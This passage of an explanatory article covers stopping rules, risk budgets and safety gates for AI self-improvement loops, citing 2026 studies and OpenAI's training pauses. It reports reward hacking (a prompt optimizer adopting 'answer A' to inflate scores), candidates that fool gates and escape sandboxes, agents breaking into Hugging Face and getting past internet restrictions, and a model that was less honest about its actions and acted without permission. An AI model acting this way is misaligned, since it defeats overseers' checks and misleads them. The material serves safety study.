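| REUSE | 96 | 0 | 7.02 |

The share of promotions that were false fell from as much as 20.7% to zero. Zero in 96 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The experiment also covered only one classification task, so the result may not carry over to coding agents. Splitting the allowance evenly also prevented false promotions, but it blocked most of the real gains with a test set this small.

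False promotions did little harm to the final program here, since accepting the best candidate of each round led to as much real improvement as REUSE did. But 75 of the accepted candidates only looked like progress, and anyone deciding when to stop would have counted them as reasons to continue.

REUSE's guarantee covers all rounds at once, so it still holds if the loop ends early. A stopping detector can use the gate's task results, as long as the improver has no access to them.

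### Gains that the next update reverses

An update can pass a sound test and still leave the system worse off one round later. *Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 64 runs with five models of three to eight billion parameters. In each run, a model retried mathematics or coding problems it had failed and kept the corrections that passed an automatic check. It then trained on two corrections at a time, which gave three candidates. Each candidate repeated the process with its own new corrections.

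One set of problems was used to select a candidate, and a separate set was used to calculate the scores. The score was the average change from the untouched model on three kinds of task: the kind the trained model had practised, less familiar problems in the same field, and general knowledge questions.

The main comparison covered 32 runs with two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The selected updates looked neutral at first, with a change of +0.02 points. After one more update, the models scored 1.76 points worse than the untouched versions. The 95% interval for this drop is 0.68 to 2.88 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

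The two models in this average changed by very different amounts. Llama-3.2-3B fell from +0.28 to −3.16, while Qwen3-4B fell only from −0.25 to −0.36. Of the other three models, two were already about 3.4 points worse after the first update and then fell further, and the result for the third was inconclusive.

Selection also made the first update look better than it was. The average across all candidates in the main comparison, selected or not, was already −0.69 points after that update.

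Most of the further loss was in the skills the models were practising. With the second update, Llama-3.2-3B lost 6.5 points on the practised tasks and almost nothing on general knowledge. A gate that checked only for losses in old skills would have missed the damage.

Dutta and colleagues tried a more cautious gate, which accepted the selected update only if it raised the score on practised tasks and lowered neither of the other two scores. It accepted about 22% of updates. The resulting score was 0.27 points lower than with no updates, with an interval for the difference from −0.80 to +0.21. The gate probably avoided most of the loss, but the study doesn't show that using it was better than leaving the models alone, and the best number of rounds in this setting may have been zero.

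These updates were unusually narrow, since each trained a model on two examples, shown 400 times in total. Larger and more varied updates may behave differently. Further experiments did not identify the cause. The method is still useful for any loop that changes weights. Before adopting an update, a tester can run one more round on a copy and compare the result with the no-update baseline. This roughly doubles the work in each round, so it is best suited to changes that are hard to reverse.

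### Adding up evidence across rounds

The gate's results can also show when to end the loop. The detector built by Yin and colleagues begins with the assumption that candidates still gain at least ε on average, where ε is the worthwhile gain, and looks for evidence against it. Each of the gate's tasks has a score X of +1, 0 or −1, as in the first section, and the detector multiplies its evidence by

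1 + λ(ε − X)

for every task. The betting fraction λ, between 0 and 0.5, controls how strongly each result counts.

Suppose ε is 0.01, λ is 0.4 and the gate has 200 tasks. A task that only the candidate solves multiplies the evidence for a plateau by 0.604, and a task that only the incumbent solves multiplies it by 1.404. A task on which both get the same result multiplies it by 1.004, because zero gain is slightly below the worthwhile gain. If both get the same result on all 200 tasks, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.004²⁰⁰, or about 2.22.

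| Rounds with no changed result | Evidence for a plateau |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 4.94 |
| 3 | 10.97 |
| 4 | 24.4 |

The loop stops when the evidence reaches 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, that threshold is 20, and the evidence reaches it in round 4. A candidate that won two tasks and lost none, a gain of exactly one point, would instead have reduced the evidence by about a fifth.

With only one running total, an early success would delay the alarm for a long time. If the first candidate solved 30 more tasks and lost none, the total would drop to about 0.0000005 and then need 22 unchanged rounds to reach the threshold of 20. The detector avoids this by starting a new total at 1 in every round and using the largest. In this example, the total started in round 2 would reach the threshold in round 5.

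Random changes also slow the detector down. If every candidate wins five tasks and loses five, the average gain is zero, yet with λ at 0.4 the evidence shrinks by about 6% a round. With λ at 0.2, it grows by 22% a round and passes 20 in the sixteenth round. Yin and colleagues handle this with two versions of the detector. One averages the evidence from λ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The other, which they use for their main results, sets λ from the task results since each total began, and would settle at about 0.2 here.

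With δ = 0.05, the average time until a false alarm is at least 20 rounds if worthwhile gains continue in every round. This doesn't limit the chance of stopping too early to 5%, and a loop with 40 useful rounds could well stop before they are over. Setting δ to 0.01 raises the minimum average to 100 rounds. In the example with no changed results, this would delay the alarm only from round 4 to round 6.

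### Which version to return

The version in use when the alarm sounds may not be the best one to keep. The round where the largest total starts is an estimate of when worthwhile gains ended, because a total that starts too early includes real gains and one that starts too late misses some flat rounds. The detector therefore returns the version in use just before that round. In the example with 30 newly solved tasks, that is the version from round 1.

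Going back to an earlier version discards every change the gate has accepted since then. If those changes raised the score only by luck, the system loses nothing. But it could also lose several real gains of half a point each, because each is smaller than ε, even though the work of finding them is already done.

Another option is to return the version with the highest score, but that score will usually be too high. In a small test, Dutta and colleagues found that choosing the best of three updates and scoring it on the same results overstated its value by 2.09 points. It is safer to compare the detector's choice with the latest version on a reserve set of tasks that the loop never used, and to keep the separate held-out tasks for the final score.

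### Results on five benchmarks

Yin and colleagues tested the detector mainly on SkillOpt, a system that repeatedly rewrites a document of skills for a language model. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model and set ε to one percentage point and δ to 0.05. Accuracy is on unseen tasks, and the last column gives the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gate's tasks | Alarm round and budget | Tokens saved | Accuracy, returned version | Accuracy, full run | Difference (95% interval) |
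|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 200 | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.43% | 82.00% | +0.43 (−1.10 to 1.96) |
| GSM8K | 200 | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.40% | 98.20% | −0.80 (−1.91 to 0.31) |
| OfficeQA | 24 | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.56% | 33.72% | −1.16 (−8.72 to 6.39) |

The OfficeQA result is much less certain than the other two. The full run improved accuracy by about 19 points, and the interval is wide enough that early stopping could have lost almost half of that gain.

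On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Yin and colleagues also tried two other models. With all three models, the version returned after stopping early scored lower than the full run's, by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 points. The interval for each difference includes zero, but the consistent direction suggests that stopping early lowers the score by about a point on this benchmark. Many teams would accept that loss, because stopping early saved at least 84% of the tokens each time.

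The detector also worked with GEPA, a system that evolves prompts by a different method. It stopped in round 5 on SearchQA and round 6 on GSM8K, with estimated savings of 74% and 66% and almost no difference in accuracy. All these savings would have been smaller if people had chosen shorter budgets for the full runs.

On SpreadsheetBench, accuracy on the gate's tasks rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11. The alarm correctly never went off, but it can also stay off when there is no progress. With 24 tasks, ε at one point and λ at 0.4, the alarm would go off only after 32 rounds without a changed result. A tester should do this calculation before the loop starts, because a small test set may make an alarm almost impossible within the budget.

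Stopping early had a different benefit on LiveMath. The detector raised an alarm in round 8 and returned the version from round 1. In round 16 of the full run, SkillOpt accepted an instruction to answer "A" without any reasoning. The score jumped because "A" was the correct answer unusually often on this benchmark.

### Comparison with patience rules and PACE

A patience rule ends the loop after a set number of rounds without a new best score. It is much simpler than the detector, and good evidence suggests that it can work. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods of training a model on its own output, running each for 15 rounds. With all six, accuracy on mathematics problems rose, levelled off and then fell. With the simplest method, it peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15.

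The versions from round 15 scored 39.0% on average, while the best version from each run averaged 47.2%. A patience rule, which stopped after two rounds without improvement and returned the best version so far, reached 47.0%. Yin and colleagues compare their detector with full-length runs, not with a patience rule, which might have achieved much of the same saving.

A patience rule, which stops the loop after a set number of rounds without a gain, easily handles large rises followed by steep falls but has more trouble with occasional gains. If each round has a one-in-three chance of a real improvement, a rule that waits two rounds will end the loop after fewer than four rounds on average, and a rule that waits five will end it after about 20. False promotions make the rule stop too late. If no candidate helps but a greedy gate accepts half of them by luck, the rule that waits five rounds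 will let the loop run for 62 useless rounds on average.

Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no test tasks. It trains a small model on one round's training data and measures how much harder the next round's data is to predict. The loop ends when this measure of novelty stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. The rule scored 46.3%, slightly below the patience rule. It could help when a loop trains on its own output and has no reliable test, but novel data can still be useless.

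PACE and the detector both multiply bets on paired results, but they solve different problems, so a loop can use both. PACE starts again with each candidate and tests whether that candidate is better. The detector carries evidence from round to round to test whether new candidates no longer improve enough to justify the resources they use.

The gate and the detector can also give conflicting results. Suppose each candidate wins six of the gate's 200 tasks and loses four, a gain of one percentage point. PACE's evidence ends at about 0.7, so the gate rejects every candidate. The detector still detects worthwhile gains and will usually let the loop continue, so the loop runs round after round without keeping any changes. Using a larger test set or combining several small changes into one candidate would help.

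### Where the detector can mislead

ε has to be set from the cost of a round and the value of a point, because the detector can't determine it. On GSM8K, raising ε from 0.2 to 5 points moved the alarm from round 7 to round 3. If later rounds cost more, ε should rise, but Yin and colleagues keep it fixed throughout a run.

A more serious problem is that the detector compares ε with the average gain across all candidates, including those the gate rejects. It could therefore stop a useful loop whose improver takes large risks. Suppose one candidate in five gains ten points and the others each lose five. The average candidate loses two points, so the evidence for a plateau grows. But a reliable gate would reject the failures and keep the successes, so the loop would gain two points a round on average. With an improver like this, a tester should also track how often large successes occur.

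OfficeQA may have been a mild case of this. Its largest total covered only four rounds of 24 tasks. If no result had changed, the evidence could have reached at most 1.6, so the alarm must have come mainly from candidates that did worse than the incumbent. Those results show that the improver was making bad proposals, but they are weaker evidence that it had no good ones left.

The detector also treats results on different tasks as independent. With λ at 0.4, a temporary fault that made the candidate fail on ten bugs in the same project would multiply the evidence by about 30 and could end the loop in a single round. If most of a round's losses come from one project, the tester should rerun the round before accepting the alarm.

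The method assumes that a plateau lasts once it begins. Past results can't reveal a late gain, such as the one that a length limit hid in the previous section. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the failures before ending the loop permanently.

The detector also cannot distinguish cheating from real improvement. On LiveMath, it avoided the instruction to answer "A" only because the improver found that instruction late. If the gate had accepted it in round 3, the jump in the score would have counted as strong evidence of continuing gains. Flat rounds would then have triggered the alarm, and the detector would probably have returned the version from round 3, which answers "A" to everything. To catch such cheating, the tester needs held-out tasks on which the trick fails, such as ones where each letter is the correct answer equally often.

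## Setting limits when the cost is a risk of serious harm

The expected-value rule, which counts each round's expected harm against it, works for losses that fall on the team itself and that the team can estimate and absorb. It can lead to bad decisions when a harm is irreversible, falls on other people or has an unknown probability.

### Where the average misleads

Suppose each round has a 95% chance of making a system 10% more valuable and a 5% chance of destroying it for good. The average value rises by 4.5% a round, so under the expected-value rule the loop should never stop. After 100 rounds, the average is about 82 times the starting value, but the chance that the system still exists is 0.6%. The average is high only because a system that survived would be worth nearly 14,000 times its starting value. A company with thousands of independent loops might accept that gamble, but a company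 with only one would have no surviving systems to make up for its loss.

An economist could reply that the scale should count ruin as a far larger loss. That's fair, but the decision then depends almost entirely on the number someone picks for ruin.

Harm to others distorts the calculation in a simpler way, because the team may count only what it would pay in compensation. In the earlier six-round example, the 400-unit loss was a customer's deleted data. If the team would compensate the customer for only a tenth of that loss, it might count the harm as 0.2 units a round instead of 2, and run three rounds instead of two. The customer bears the rest of the risk without a say in the decision.

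Limits are hardest to set when the probability of harm is unknown. If a loop has run for 300 rounds without an accident, the chance of one could still be 1% a round, because a loop that risky would have a clean record about 5% of the time. Ruling out a chance of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean rounds. For a harm of a million units, the expected harm per round is 100 units if the chance is one in 10,000 and 1 unit if it is one in a million, and few loops will run long enough to show which probability is right. Old rounds may also be poor evidence once the improver has changed.

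People may not even agree on which event to assign a probability to. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that met in October to list conditions for starting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one. The suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members had different scenarios in mind.

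### A price or a fixed limit

A team can put a price on risk, as the expected-value rule does, or set a limit that no benefit can buy off.

Pricing risk avoids some odd results of fixed limits. Under a limit of 1%, a risk of 0.9% carries no penalty, while a risk of 1.1% is forbidden even if it would bring a hundred times the benefit. A limit of zero would forbid everything, including stopping, since the version already in use carries some risk too. Pricing also lets a team work out how much a safeguard is worth.

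But weighing expected harm against expected benefit is only as reliable as the forecast of the benefit, which often comes from whoever wants to continue, possibly the system itself. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 units is an expected loss of 100 units, so a forecast gain of 101 units is enough to justify the risk. A fixed limit on risk removes the temptation to inflate the forecast, and people can set it before anyone has a promising candidate. It also suits risks to outsiders, who might consent to a ceiling on the danger they face but not to a value that someone else put on the harm. Leading AI developers have adopted limits of this kind. The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate.

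It seems best to set a fixed limit on the risk of serious harm and weigh all other downsides against the benefits. The limit has to cover the whole run because small risks add up.

### Risk budgets

A risk budget is an upper limit on the total probability of serious harm over all rounds. If each round has a 0.1% chance of causing such harm, the chance that at least one of 1,000 rounds causes it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting the risk of each round therefore limits the total risk only if the number of rounds is also limited.

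If the length of the run is known, the team can divide the budget evenly. A budget of 1.65% over 40 rounds allows about 0.04% a round. If the run has no set end, the allowance has to shrink fast enough to keep the total within the budget. One schedule allows a probability of 0.01/n² in round n, which is 1% in round 1, 0.25% in round 2 and 0.01% in round 10. The total stays below 0.01 × π²/6, or 1.65%, however many rounds follow. An allowance of 0.01/n also shrinks towards zero, but its total passes 1.65% in round 3, reaches 7.5% by round 1,000 and grows without limit.

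Adding up the allowances is safe even if accidents in different rounds are related, because the chance of at least one accident is never more than the sum of the chances for each round. REUSE, the whole-run gate from the previous section, uses the same arithmetic to limit false promotions.

The hard part is showing that a round stays within its allowance. By round 100, the schedule allows one chance in a million, and confirming this by testing would take about three million trials without a failure. A team therefore has to combine several safeguards. Suppose 2% of candidates are dangerous, the gate misses 5% of those, and the sandbox (the isolated environment where candidates run) fails to contain 1% of those it misses. Multiplying these gives a 0.001% risk per round, or about 1% over 1,000 rounds.

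Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Candidates that fool the gate may also be better than most at escaping the sandbox. If half of them escape, the risk is 0.05% a round and about 39% over 1,000 rounds. Testers should therefore try the sandbox on candidates that have already passed the gate, not on typical ones.

The count of rounds should also carry over when a team restarts a loop. Otherwise, the team could claim the 1% allowance for round 1 again each time, and ten restarts would add ten percentage points of permitted risk. Copies running side by side should share one budget.

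### What a strict gate costs

Can a gate keep within a risk budget forever and still let the system improve? Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this into two conditions. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the update in round n if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ, the true positive rate, the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. The conditions are

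δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The first limits total risk. The second means the expected number of accepted safe updates grows without limit, which rules out a gate that stays safe by rejecting everything. Scrivens counts every safe update as useful, even if it achieves nothing.

A finite total can still be large. Scrivens calls a system that meets the first condition "almost surely safe", but the condition guarantees only a nonzero chance of never accepting an unsafe update. If a million unsafe updates each have the same probability of being accepted, and those probabilities add up to 1, that chance is 37%.

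Most practical gates are classifiers, which score each update on features such as test results and accept it if the score is high enough. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap on these features, so a stricter threshold also rejects more safe updates. The table applies his formula for the best possible classifier when the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves with means one standard deviation apart.

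| Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% |

More generally, TPRₙ can't exceed C × δₙ^β, where C and β are constants and β is below 1. Scrivens proves that if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, for some p above 1, the total of TPRₙ is finite too, so a classifier can't meet both conditions. With the schedule of 0.01/n² and the bell curves above, a loop that offered a safe update in every round would accept an average of about a quarter of one update in total, however long it ran.

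This proof doesn't cover some schedules that have a finite total but shrink very slowly. For those, Scrivens calculates the most safe updates that a classifier can accept in a fixed number of rounds. With a million rounds and a total δ of 1, the ceiling is 87, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that could prove half of the safe updates safe. This gap depends heavily on how well the classifier works. If the bell curves were three standard deviations apart instead of one, the ceiling would be about 40,000. However, Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical systems, so it would be rash to count on a separation of three standard deviations.

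A verification gate avoids the trade-off by accepting an update only with a proof that it is safe, so δₙ is zero in every round and accepting updates uses none of the budget. In Scrivens's example, people start from a version they know is safe by a margin m. If moving the system's parameters a distance d can worsen the outcome by at most L × d, then every version closer than m/L to the starting one is safe. The gate therefore only has to measure the distance.

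He tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted a version as safe if its errors in predicting text stayed below twice their usual level. All 50 changes he sampled within the permitted distance were safe, and he estimated that the gate accepts 35% of safe changes. But he estimated L from samples rather than proving it, so the guarantee depends on that estimate, and a model can predict text well and still cause serious harm. The gate also keeps every version close to the original unless someone verifies a new starting point.

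Scrivens notes that his results assume continuous changes to parameters, so they may not cover the bug-fixing agent's edits to a page of text. He also notes that they matter less for short runs. Over 100 rounds with a total δ of 1, a classifier could accept about nine safe updates, which might be all the team needs.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

The main theorem of *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), covered in the first section, establishes a limit that doesn't depend on overlapping scores. Any gate that always finishes will misjudge some candidates. The proof constructs a candidate that runs a copy of the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help if the gate must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. Hiding the gate's code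 makes such a candidate harder to write, but one still exists.

A time limit on each evaluation blocks this construction, because a candidate that runs the entire gate inside itself can't finish in time. But the paper shows that accepted updates can still make a system worse. Suppose the bug-fixing agent can repair ten kinds of bug but needs two hours for each, and the gate allows one hour. The agent scores 0 out of 10. Each round makes it fast enough to repair one kind of bug within the hour but unable to repair another. Its score rises each time, so the gate accepts every update. After five rounds, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of kinds the agent can repair with enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. A test with a three-hour limit would expose the loss, and the paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget.

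Neither paper shows that self-improvement is unsafe in practice or that good gates are impossible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* concerns the worst case, and an ordinary improver may never write a candidate that contains its own gate. A team can also restrict what updates may change, or demand a proof with each one, as the Gödel machine does, though such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorems of *The Self-Improvement Problem* don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a computable procedure. That gate can still fail, since people also approve bad updates.

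*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a practical compromise. The system's developers proved five rules for accepting updates and tested the rest. The proofs checked every case, but only within a limited scope. The developers rechecked the system at each release and did not claim that later versions would pass. Their evidence that the gate still allows improvement comes from one run with specific models, and they graded the results themselves.

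### Measuring drift

Serious harm is rare, so a limit on it needs some earlier warning sign. One candidate is drift, a gradual move away from how the system originally behaved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure it by comparing a model's current answer with its first answer and calculating

0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in distribution + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

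The change in meaning is measured as the distance between numerical representations of the two answers. The distribution term measures how far the spread of recent answers has moved. The structure term covers length, lists and code blocks, and the vocabulary term covers word frequency. The researchers fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to a small set of answers that people had labelled for drift. A run ends if the index passes the threshold, quality stops changing for three rounds, or the estimated risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.

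They tested the method on the language model Qwen3-8B with 63 tasks of each kind and up to 20 rounds per task.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications, so truthfulness accounted for the largest share. It also improved least and drifted most. These results suggest that a team should set tighter limits for some skills than for others.

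These results are weak evidence about drift in a loop that makes lasting changes, because the model only revised its answers under new prompts and its weights stayed the same. Sahoo and colleagues report no run without the safeguards, so we can't tell whether the safeguards prevented anything. They also give the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

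A more basic problem with the index is that a corrected answer has to differ from the wrong one it replaces, so the index could flag a good repair and miss a harmful change. If the bug-fixing agent added a single line that deleted a customer's data, its answer would look almost the same as before. The method has a separate stop for broken rules, but it ends the run only when a round satisfies none of the rules. People therefore have good reason to look at the system when the index is high, but they can't treat a low index as evidence of safety.

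### Whose costs count

A risk budget can also cover too little if each team counts only the risk from its own self-improvement loop. If 20 teams each limit their chance of causing serious harm to 1%, and their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm can reach 18%. People outside the teams are exposed to this combined risk.

The benefits and dangers of an improvement also spread beyond the laboratory that makes it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models whether each gain in AI research ability produces enough further gains to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The ratio of the two is the reproduction number, and above 1 the gains amplify themselves. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from each other's published results, tools and staff. Neither would amplify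 its gains alone, but together their number is 1.1. Each could truthfully report that its own loop was under control while contributing to a shared process that was not. The model is theoretical, and Burtsev does not estimate the numbers for real laboratories.

To protect the public, a budget would therefore have to cover the whole field, and someone other than the teams would have to divide it among them.

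### Gans's argument that an AI might refuse to improve itself

An AI might have reasons of its own to limit self-improvement. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such an AI takes over all the world's resources to make more of them. Gans, an economist, argues that it might not, for the following reasons:

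1. The AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. To gain power, meaning the ability to take resources from others, it would need an AI that specialises in gaining power.
3. That second AI would have a different goal, would want more resources than the paperclip AI could spare, and would be stronger. The paperclip AI would therefore have the same problem controlling it that people have in controlling AI.
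4. The second AI would take everything, and nobody would make any paperclips.
5. The paperclip AI foresees this and prefers some paperclips to none, so it never switches the second AI on.

The paperclip AI would still build research AIs, because they couldn't seize its resources. The research AIs wouldn't build a power-seeking AI either, because it would take their resources. Gans concludes that people could keep control of such a system.

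The argument depends mostly on the first premise. If an AI can improve itself directly and keep its goal, it creates no second party to fear, and Gans accepts that the control problem then returns. He says his paper can't settle whether that case is realistic. Current self-improvement loops look more like direct improvement, since the bug-fixing agent edits its own instructions and goes on fixing bugs.

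A superintelligent AI might also be better than people at giving its successor a safe goal, such as handing over whatever it collects. Gans replies that the successor could never be certain its work was finished. He argues that because being switched off is irreversible, it would keep gathering power in case it was still needed. He may be right, but he doesn't show that a superintelligent designer couldn't write a goal that lets its successor stop despite a little doubt.

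The fifth step also requires foresight, so the argument gives no reason to expect an AI to refuse if it can build a dangerous successor but can't predict how that successor will behave. An AI that did refuse would do so to protect paperclips, so it might reject upgrades that people want and accept research that harms them. Whether a system stops when people tell it about a risk is a separate question, tested directly in the next section.

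### When a rival faces the same choice

Gans's model contains only one AI. If a rival were about to build the dangerous successor anyway, refusing to build it might not prevent any harm. Conitzer analyses this problem for companies or countries as a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1 and causes expected damage r to both parties. He first assumes that the damage doubles if both start.

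| Damage r | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 each | 0.75 for the starter, −0.25 for the other | 0 each |
| 3/4 | −0.5 each | 0.25 for the starter, −0.75 for the other | 0 each |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −0.5 for the starter, −1.5 for the other | 0 each |

When r is 1/4, both parties should start, and both gain. When r is 3/2, neither should start, whatever the other does. The middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. This happens whenever r is between 1/2 and 1.

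Conitzer then assumes that a second process adds no damage. This would hold if, for example, recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. With r at 3/2, each party now gets −0.5 if both start. A party that holds back while its rival starts gets −1.5, so it should start if its rival does. If the rival holds back, it should hold back too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, a game where cooperation is best for everyone but only worthwhile if the others cooperate.

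Conitzer gives the example of two neighbours who share a house that may be built from extremely flammable materials. Both like candles. If one lights them, the other may as well too, because the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Both would prefer that nobody lit any, and Conitzer thinks people would end up both lighting them mainly out of habit.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement needs enforcement because each party gains by breaking it. In a Stag Hunt, neither party gains by breaking it if the other complies, so reliable evidence about what the rival is doing might be enough to keep the agreement in place.

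Conitzer suspects the truth is somewhere between his two assumptions. If the second process adds damage equal to a share s of the damage done by the first, joining a rival that has already started is worthwhile whenever s × r is below 1, which for r = 3/2 means any share below two-thirds. The argument that "they'll do it anyway" can therefore hold for each party even when joining in adds considerably to the damage.

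The model assumes that both parties know r and suffer equally. It leaves out people who share the damage but not the benefit, so even the outcome in the first row of the table could be bad overall. Conitzer also doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate r.

### Halting training in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its own work several times in 2026, despite competition. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

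A larger pause followed in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

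OpenAI also introduced a rule that makes stopping the default. Help Net Security reports that if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This suits harms of unknown probability because staff don't have to estimate the risk before acting. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activities it covers.

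In September, the company paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that this model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

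People made these decisions, mostly after something had gone wrong. With a safety case, developers would have to make the argument for safety before training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety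 cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

A self-improvement loop makes a safety case harder to write because the system keeps changing after people have approved the argument. The case for the bug-fixing agent might include the claim that no version can reach customer data during training, supported by testers' failed attempts to do so. That claim would still be true after an edit to the agent's instructions if the sandbox blocked access regardless of what the agent tried, but not after an update that gave the agent a new network tool. The case should therefore list the changes it covers, and the loop should stop for a new review before making any others.

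A developer that pauses for such a review can still fall behind a rival that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that in December the company called for limits that would apply to every laboratory, but did not specify where to set the first one.

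## Testing whether the system stops by its own decision

People ordered the training pauses of 2026. A team that wants to let the system decide when to pause training needs evidence that the system would decide well. A run ended by a person, a budget or an outside detector doesn't provide that evidence, as the first section explained.

### Leaving the decision to the system

To test the system's own judgement, the tester switches off the detector, allows far more rounds than the task needs, and gives the system a command it can use to end the loop. The system must also be allowed to stop without producing a result. In the test from the first section, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days to answer an open research question and required every agent to produce a paper. They think this requirement may be why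 one agent, after all its ideas had failed, wrote a paper arguing that no solution existed.

Many agent systems push the model to continue. Prime Intellect, a company that had agents look for faster ways to train a small language model, resends its opening prompt whenever the model gets stuck. Kirgis and colleagues mention a public leaderboard whose operators prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. It is hard to tell from the length of such a run when the model would have stopped on its own. But if the log records the model's first attempt to stop, the forced rounds after it show what the model would have missed by stopping then.

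A crash can also look like a decision to stop. A software fault kept ending the research agents' sessions, so Kirgis and colleagues added a repair that restarted one agent 14 times and the other five times. The log should therefore record whether the stop command, a limit, an error or a person ended each run.

### Scoring early and late stops

Suppose the bug-fixing agent gets a task where we know when more rounds stop helping (see the section on building test tasks). The first four rounds have expected gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and later rounds gain nothing. Each point is worth $1,000, which counts as one unit. The table shows how much value the agent loses, compared with stopping at the best point, at three costs per round.

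| Agent stops after | Cost 1.5 | Cost 3 | Cost 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 9.5 (early) | 6 (early) | 2 (early) |
| 1 round | 3 (early) | 1 (early) | 0 |
| 2 rounds | 0.5 (early) | 0 | 2 (late) |
| 3 rounds | 0 | 1 (late) | 6 (late) |
| 4 rounds | 0.5 (late) | 3 (late) | 11 (late) |

The score should be the value lost rather than the number of rounds by which the system misses the best stopping point, because errors of the same number of rounds can lose different amounts. Stopping one round late loses half a unit at the lowest cost and two units at the highest.

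The tester should also keep separate totals for losses from stopping too early and losses from stopping too late. If half of the agent's runs stop after round 1 and half after round 3, the average stop is after round 2, which is the right stopping point at a cost of 3, but every run loses one unit. A single average loss would show that something was wrong, but not whether the agent stops too early or too late.

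These losses are calculated from expected gains, so luck doesn't affect the mark. An agent that stops after round 3 at a cost of 1.5 has decided correctly, even if round 4 would have gained five points by chance.

On real work, nobody knows the expected gains in advance, so the tester can save the agent's state when it stops and force several copies to continue. Suppose each point on the held-out score is worth one unit of resources. If two more rounds use 3 units and raise the score by 5 points on average, stopping lost about 2 units. If they raise it by only 1 point, stopping saved about 2. This test may understate the loss from stopping early, because a model that has decided to stop may use the extra rounds poorly. To check whether the agent stopped too late, the tester scores the saved version from each earlier round.

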